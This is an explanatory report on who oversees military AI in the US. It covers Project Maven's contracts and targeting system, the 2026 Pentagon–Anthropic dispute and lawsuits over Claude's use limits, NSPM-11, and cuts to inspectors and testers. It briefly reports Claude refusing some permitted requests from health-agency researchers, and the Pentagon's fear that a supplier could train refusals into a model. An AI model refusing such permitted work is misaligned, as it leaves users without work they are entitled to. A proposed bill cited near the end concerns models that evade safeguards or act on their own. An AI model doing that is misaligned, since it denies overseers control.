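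Project Maven still had to follow federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers four contracts and one research agreement from 2018 to 2020. An Army contracting officer administered them, an official at the Army laboratory managed them from day to day, and Maven's chief monitored the technical work. The inspector general found that all three had followed the rules. However, the chief was checking work that he wanted done, so the Army officials provided more independent control.

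The inspector general criticised the Maven team for never writing down how it monitored contractors, because that knowledge could be lost when staff left. The team wrote the procedures before the final report came out.

Maven also lacked some of the usual controls. Until late 2023 it was not a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. It therefore had no guaranteed long-term funding, and the armed services had little reason to plan training and maintenance for it. The usual operational test before full production was also a poor fit for software bought this way. The project hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, which probably found more faults than one large test at the end would have, but MORSE was working for the project whose software it tested.

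Some companies began work before they had a finished contract, and others accepted a loss. Probasco treats this as a sign of commitment. It also means public contract records understate how much work companies did and how many took part. She could confirm at least 21 companies, while her interviewees put the number as high as 70.

### Google's withdrawal

Work's memo made Maven's purpose public but named no suppliers. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was providing image-recognition software. Thousands of Google employees then signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. This did not reassure the employees, because the work could still contribute to killing and they did not think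 Google could pass the moral responsibility to its customer.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons but allowed other military work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since, according to CSIS. Google has recently agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

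The resistance in this dispute came from a supplier's employees, who had no formal role in overseeing the Pentagon. They could act because they found out what their company was doing and could threaten its reputation and its ability to keep staff. Their resistance changed who built Maven, but the project continued.

The dispute also made later objections from suppliers less likely. Companies that joined after 2018 knew what the work was and what had happened at Google. Probasco found their employees excited and proud to work with soldiers, and some were keen to deploy abroad. She interviewed people who had chosen to take part, so their enthusiasm does not show how engineers in general felt. But it suggests that a project can end up with few likely objectors simply because they choose not to join, even if nobody draws up a restrictive access list.

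Maven also became harder to follow. At an open industry day in October 2017, its director discussed progress with more than 300 people from companies and universities, according to Air University. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general completed its *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which remains classified. By 2023 the trade publication Defense Daily was describing the whole programme as "largely classified", in *Maven AI/ML Platform Contributing Big Time To Operations, NGA Chief Says*. Officials may have said less because of the Google dispute, but Maven was also moving from trials into live operations, which would have made it more secret anyway.

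### From labelling video to choosing targets

Work's memo gave Maven only intelligence tasks. Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence to combat, and he found an ally in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the 18th Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, they shifted Maven's focus to finding targets and firing at them, which resulted in the Maven Smart System.

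The system shows information from many sources on one map. In 2024, the military command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The system then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, can order the strike from the same screen, and watches the result.

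A conventional programme would normally have needed a new formal requirement before making such a change, which would have given other offices a chance to object. Maven's research contracts let the team change direction without one, so it could easily make what was probably the most important decision in the project's history. The change also gave some support to the Google employees' worry, since a project that began by labelling video was helping soldiers choose targets within a few years.

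Scarlet Dragon produced the best-known measurement of Maven's value. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

This comparison is from 2023 and 2024 and was not a controlled test. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023. Her study does not give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either group. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq worked in a war. CSIS calls the result the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco and adds no data.

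A large saving in labour is still plausible, since Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. But a small team can also work quickly and make mistakes. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The interviews contain some evidence about errors. One soldier concluded early on that the technology did not work, and operators later switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. Human review is supposed to work this way, but it depends on operators having enough time, and some other source of information, to notice the mistake.

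### Changes of owner

Maven left the intelligence under secretary's office in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the labelled data, algorithms, testing and platform, its director said that April, according to MeriTalk. The NGA inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) dates the transfer of operational control to December 2022. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took the parts that did not involve imagery and also paid for the Maven Smart System's licences.

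On 7 November 2023 the NGA's part of Maven became a program of record, which gave it a regular place in the defence budget and brought in a second inspector general. But the NGA is an intelligence agency, and the details of its budget are secret. Outside auditors also declined to give an opinion on its 2025 financial statements because they could not get enough evidence. That problem was not specific to Maven, but it makes any figure for Maven's cost at the agency harder to trust.

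The public could follow the software licences more easily. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg then issued almost two dozen instructions in a memo of 9 March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He ordered the NGA to transfer administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System to a programme office in the CDAO, within 30 days according to GovConWire. The system was to become a program of record by the end of September, and its contracts were to move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

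The NGA's 2023 announcement covered its imagery work, while this 2026 memo covers the software platform that displays the results and helps plan strikes. Both concern a program of record called Maven, so reports of the memo can seem to contradict the earlier announcement. Manson read the memo as leaving the NGA's own programme unchanged, at least in theory.

| Period | Who ran it | Where the money appeared | Main outside checks |
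|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Intelligence under secretary | Mostly research contracts through the Army | Steering group, Army contracting staff, Pentagon inspector general |
| 2022–March 2026 | NGA for imagery; CDAO for the rest | Secret NGA budget; public Palantir contract | Inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA |
| From March 2026 | CDAO for the Maven Smart System | Its own budget line, under Feinberg's plan | Pentagon inspector general; Congress through the budget |

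The new arrangement should make the total cost easier to see. In its published 2027 budget documents, the Pentagon requests more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). But individual orders may become harder to trace, because the Army's agreement with Palantir is worth up to $10 billion and also covers other software.

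The move also weakened one internal check. The NGA had been the "authorising official" for the Maven Smart System, so it decided whether the security risks were acceptable, while the CDAO paid for the licences. Feinberg gave that authority to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation includes the new programme office, as *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, the CDAO's profile of the system's director, confirms. One part of the Pentagon would now both promote the software and decide whether it was secure enough to use. The under secretary could also adjust the memo's timetable if a step threatened to disrupt delivery to the troops.

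It is less clear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline. In August an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock Gains Nearly 2% After William Blair Flags Palantir’s Maven System* reports that the Pentagon had formally made the designation, but also quotes investment analysts who called the status only "potential".

### Use and review in 2025 and 2026

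The Maven Smart System reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and attributed the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* (The Vanguard USA) reports that in October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. Marines had previously used the system only in selected units and on one classified network, according to *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* (UA.News).

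The system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, reported 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These official strike counts do not show how many targets Maven found first, how often a person rejected its suggestion, or how many strikes hit the wrong target. A military with more aircraft and munitions in range would also hit more targets, whatever software it used.

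Maven now uses large language models, which process text, alongside its image-recognition software. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster than before. This single estimate doesn't show whether the people checking the results had become any faster.

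The NGA created a process for accrediting its AI models and by late 2025 had approved two, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA opened a joint evaluation of the project on their own initiative, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*. They finished it on 10 February 2026.

The full evaluation is classified, but the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) published a summary. It found that the NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its work and had followed Pentagon policy, but had no formal process for deciding which new AI capabilities to build first or how to maintain them. Four years earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had similarly found that staff working on Maven's contracts had followed the rules but had not written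 down enough of how they worked.

The two inspectors general differed in what they made public. *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, a public web page from the Pentagon's inspector general, lists the report's only recommendation as "Report is Classified". The NGA's inspector general published a recommendation to document a process, with milestones and a maintenance plan. The classified version may contain sensitive details. If it doesn't, the Pentagon's office withheld management advice that the NGA's office thought safe to publish.

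Less than a month after that evaluation, which had addressed its advice to the NGA, Feinberg ordered the agency to give up part of the work, the Maven Smart System. On 29 June the Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG) opened its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which will check what happened to the open recommendations from five reports, including the classified Maven report and a 2024 evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI.

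### Speed and accountability

Maven's supporters can make a good case that speed and accountability go together. A senior official approved the shortcut in writing, the general counsel's office helped oversee it, and inspectors found staff had obeyed the purchasing rules. Frequent trials also let users find faults early. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco doubted that Maven would have grown so quickly if the Pentagon had made it a program of record sooner, and wondered whether formal status would now stifle it. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders.) But she said the system raises "really gnarly questions" and is moving into areas where Congress would want more oversight.

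Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". When DefenseScoop asked how the change would affect commands using Maven, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security. Palantir referred questions back to the Pentagon. A former senior defence official pointed out that the department was then publishing videos of its strikes on Iran, so it was discussing some operations publicly. The same official suspected that such a rushed transition had left security flaws, but gave no example.

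The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some test results secret. If Iran knew that Maven missed vehicles in fog or under a certain kind of netting, it would move its missiles accordingly. But an inspector general could publish other facts without telling an enemy how to hide: whether independent testers have measured the error rate, how often they repeat the test, and who must act when accuracy falls below a set level.

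So far, outsiders have better evidence about Maven's contracts than about its accuracy. The 2022 evaluation explains who monitored the contractors and under which rules, so readers can judge its finding. The published summary of the 2026 evaluation covers how well the NGA adopted Maven, but not how often the software misidentifies objects. Inspectors may have examined that question in the classified text or in the secret 2019 report. Members of Congress with the right clearances could ask about it, but voters have to rely on what the Pentagon tells them.

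## Commercial AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks, 2024–2026

Project Maven began with image-recognition software that companies wrote for one military task. By 2024 the Pentagon was also using large language models that companies had designed for ordinary customers and sold with terms of use. It relied most heavily on Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product, and the dispute soon involved the president, two federal courts and Congress.

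### The rules of October 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers to American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and the safety and trustworthiness of AI. Alongside the memorandum, the White House published a separate framework listing what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could not do with AI.

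The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies could not use AI to estimate casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff were overseeing it. A human had to stay involved in every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework did not ban autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon covered in its own Directive 3000.09. That directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force.

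Agencies could go ahead with other sensitive uses, labelled "high-impact", if they assessed the risks, tested the system, trained its operators and kept monitoring it. They had to list these uses every year. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards in writing. The bans were public, but Biden put further instructions in a classified annex.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that clear rules would speed up adoption, because officials who are unsure whether a system is safe or permitted tend to hold back. This fits what Jack Goldsmith observed about vague laws at the CIA. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the agencies would be policing themselves. Publishing the bans at least let employees recognise violations, but the waivers and the annex were mostly not public. Biden had also made the rules by memorandum, so the next president could cancel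 them without Congress's approval.

### The January strategy and the ultimatum

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

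The strategy also set up a body that could waive requirements found only in the department's own rules. Those rules include Directive 3000.09 and govern many security approvals and test procedures. The body could not waive statutes, so the Pentagon still had to notify Congress of new special access programmes. The arrangement was an authorised shortcut, because Hegseth had the power to relax his own department's rules and did so openly. Overseers would still need a record of each waiver to know which safeguards the body had waived for a particular system.

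Anthropic had been a trusted supplier until then. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (since renamed the Super Intelligence Office) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

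In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March.

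Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

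Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

He made a formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not get the determination itself until 19 March, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

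### Who decides what the model is for

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress and the courts set limits on both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, its executives hold power over the armed forces, and they would normally use it without seeing the intelligence behind the operation. A department with many suppliers would also have to track which tasks each model could be used for.

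The Pentagon also worried that a company with strong views about a mission could train reluctance into its language model. Engineers cannot learn everything a model will refuse to do by reading its code, so troops might discover the problem in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that a refusal at such a moment could lead to deaths.

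Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic knew how Claude failed, and that the model was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people and be limited mainly by the work of reading them, which a model can do without the agency breaking any law.

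The history of STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme, supports his position more than he seems to have argued. A clause permitting all lawful uses would have allowed the programme, because the government relied on one lawyer's secret opinion that it was legal. The limits in a supplier's contract do not depend on such an opinion.

Anthropic's two contract clauses limiting the Pentagon's use of Claude were weaker than either side made them sound. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. It would have relied on the department to obey them, or on someone inside to report a breach.

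Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about whether the government could also label Anthropic a danger to national security.

### Presidential memorandum NSPM-11

Trump replaced Biden's rules on 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars". For *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay. For *adaptation*, they should buy commercial or open-source systems from many suppliers, and customise or build their own where those are inadequate. For *assurance*, systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and companies must not be able to disable or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval.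 For *accountability*, commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use lawful, and agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

That last ban does not settle Amodei's point, because he was worried about surveillance that existing law allows.

Trump gave officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others, which put the deadlines at 3 September and 3 October.

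| Deadline | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 90 days | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
| 90 days | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
| 90 days | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
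| 120 days | Speed up buying from several suppliers | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence (DNI), agencies with intelligence offices |
| 120 days | Help willing AI companies protect their models from theft | Secretaries of War and Energy, DNI, NSA director |
| 120 days | Start exchanges of data and models across secure networks | The same four officials |
| 120 days | Begin a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
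| 120 days | Create a training curriculum | DNI, Secretary of War |
| 120 days | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks | DNI, Secretary of War, NSA director |
| 120 days | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War through the NSA director; DNI |

The memorandum also changes what a supplier risks by objecting. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, such as for an urgent operation or a test, but must personally report it in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The public text does not require a report to Congress.

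The clause covers more than the dispute that prompted it, since a company that knowingly helped an agency spy unlawfully would also be acting against the accountability pillar. But the agency itself would decide whether to punish a supplier for helping it, so the clause will probably be used mainly against companies that refuse.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give troops and intelligence staff the best systems while keeping clear lines of accountability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as lip service.

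*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate, more mixed assessments by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military technologies at the Pentagon, found more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approved of holding human commanders responsible but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the ban on suppliers' "kill switches" settled who controls a deployed system, but not whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable. He wanted Congress to decide.

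The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revised weapons directive, though its deadline passed in September. Officials had expected an update anyway, since the last one dates from January 2023. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a letter to the department, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident that would lead to American forces losing access to foreign bases.

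The classified annex is harder to track. Trump did not require anyone to announce it or publish a summary, so the White House could have issued it on time without the public knowing. Biden's annex was also secret, but his list of banned uses was public. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its "associated guidance". The new memorandum's bans are much more general, and it doesn't mention nuclear weapons, for instance. A rule on nuclear weapons may exist in the annex or elsewhere, but the public can no longer point to the one in Biden's framework.

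### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. A federal court in San Francisco heard the challenge under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers military procurement, along with complaints about the orders of 27 February. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

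Anthropic won an early ruling in San Francisco, where the judge suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The government appealed. In Washington, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The government also narrowed its position in court, to far less than the ban on all business with Anthropic that Hegseth had announced. The Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

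On 27 August the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. The government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the model was running on a military network, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

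The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The judge called the government's actions unlawful retaliation for speech. She noted that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation and told the company "we are very close here".

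The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary.

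The judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at a civilian health agency. According to the San Francisco ruling, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The judges also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei denied that the company had ever objected to particular operations.

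Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand at once.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Did the Pentagon's procedural errors matter? | Yes | No, the court called them harmless |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to a refused contract term |
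| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains why only one court required a hostile motive, but it does not obviously explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both had the same basic facts and record. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

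The majority's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory offer updates. The same is true of every AI company. The Pentagon would reply that only Anthropic had told the department which lawful tasks it would not support. That difference is real, but the next supplier with concerns may decide it is safer not to raise them.

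Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the court had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) expected it to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own systems and contracts, but the wider measures are blocked.

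### Eight replacements

In May, without waiting for the courts to rule, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information up to Secret, and the more restricted Impact Level 7 networks. The announcement mentions no limit on use other than lawfulness.

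Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven's. Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The move slightly overran the chief information officer's original 180-day deadline, which expired on 2 September, but the department was by then working to a deadline of 30 September.

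Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead in AI can change within weeks. This is the best argument for the new arrangement, and it would hold without the dispute. He also said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. But he had led the negotiations against Anthropic, and he offered no measurements.

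An unnamed official gave Vincent a less favourable account of GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The difference reflects the government's tools as much as the model, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The War Department had claimed in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. Access may vary between users, or the official and the department may mean different things by "agent".

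### Training on classified data

Commercial models contain little information about secret sensors or intelligence reports. The Pentagon has planned to let companies train models on classified data, which could make them much more useful to analysts and planners. Such training would also weaken the system of compartments that restricts access to the data.

An agency protects a secret document by controlling who can open it. Training a model on secret documents makes this harder, because the model absorbs patterns and sometimes exact passages from millions of documents into one set of numbers, its weights. Suppose a company trains a model on reports from three compartments. An analyst admitted to only one of them could ask an innocent question and receive the name of an informant from another. The safe rule would be to admit only people cleared for all three, but so few are that the model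 would be of little use. Engineers can train a model to withhold such answers, but they can't guarantee that it always will. It is also difficult to remove what a model has learned from a single document.

An alternative is to leave the documents in a database and let the model retrieve only those the user is allowed to read. This preserves the need-to-know rule, but the model learns less from the material as a whole.

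Model weights that contain government secrets would probably fall under the classification order, unlike a firm's private research. The firm would then need cleared engineers and secure buildings, and anyone who stole the model would also be stealing intelligence. An inspector general who wanted to test the model might need access to every compartment that supplied its training data.

Trump's June memorandum adds to the pressure to combine data by calling for model exchanges "accessible across multiple enclaves". But under a Pentagon rule that took effect on 8 September, approved AI services used for proprietary software development must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train public models or models outside the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule would still allow training for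 a model that stays within the department.

### Inspectors, lawyers and testers since 2025

While the Pentagon was buying these models, the administration weakened several offices that might have slowed the purchases. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The dismissal emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. By law the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump had given neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have dismissed them again after giving notice.

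Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. He said he did not want lawyers in those posts who would be roadblocks to the president's orders. In May he cut the operational test office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found that much of its work was redundant or not required by law, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

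These changes apply to the whole department, and their effect on a particular AI system is difficult to trace. The inspector general's office kept working on AI after its head was dismissed, and finished its latest evaluation of Maven. The dismissal may still have influenced what investigators chose to pursue or how bluntly they wrote, but readers can't tell from the published reports.

The loss of testers is more worrying because their workload was growing. Language models change every few months, and the Pentagon now has eight suppliers to check instead of one. Trump's memorandum assigns the preparation of standard test methods to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, and does not mention the operational test office. The NSA has the skills for this, but unlike the test office, it is part of the intelligence system that will use the models.

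Lawyers and safety reviewers are also under more pressure to approve new systems quickly. A Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, finish legal reviews in about 10 days and give written reasons for any refusal. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement. The memo does not cover language models, but it changes the incentives that make career officials cautious, because reviewers must now justify refusals but not approvals. Future investigators could also use the written refusals to see which warnings the department overrode.

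### Where control went

Michael gained the most control inside the Pentagon. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified its designation and supervised the search for replacements. Hegseth's deputy also gave him authority over the security approval of the Maven Smart System. The White House gained control too, because its advisers now receive every report of an exception to the contract-termination rule. Suppliers lost influence. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose only the business, but a company that objects today has seen the government try to cut a rival off from the whole defence industry.

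Little of this involved hiding a programme from overseers. Hegseth and Trump published their orders, and the lawsuits made private emails and Michael's memo public. The designation is a doubtful shortcut rather than an evasion of oversight. The Pentagon skipped steps meant to let Anthropic respond first, and the courts disagree about whether that matters.

The dismissal of the inspectors general comes closer to oversight evasion. Trump had the power to remove them, but he failed to give Congress the notice that is meant to let it object before a removal takes effect. There is no public evidence, however, that he dismissed them to conceal an AI programme. Hegseth had the authority to cut the test office, and Congress could reverse the cuts by setting a minimum staff level in law.

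Members of Congress have started to respond. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the autonomous-weapons directive to software that plans missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes such rules, a defence secretary could no longer waive them as internal policy.

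In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill about the suppliers themselves (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Its main terms would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their models' weights and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted on their own. The companies would also have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

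The bill would have given the Pentagon better evidence about Claude than Michael's four-page memo did. But the companies would have sent their reports to the Pentagon, which is also their customer. Legislators would still have had to ask the department whether it had acted on a warning.

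## Testing frontier models: the National Security Agency or a civilian institute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a customer may do with a model after buying it. In 2026 officials and companies also argued about who should test new models before release and how much of the testing the public should see. They focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because some had become very good at breaking into computers. A small civilian office in the Commerce Department had been testing them. In June President Trump assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were skilled enough at hacking to need special handling.

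### The Commerce Department's testers

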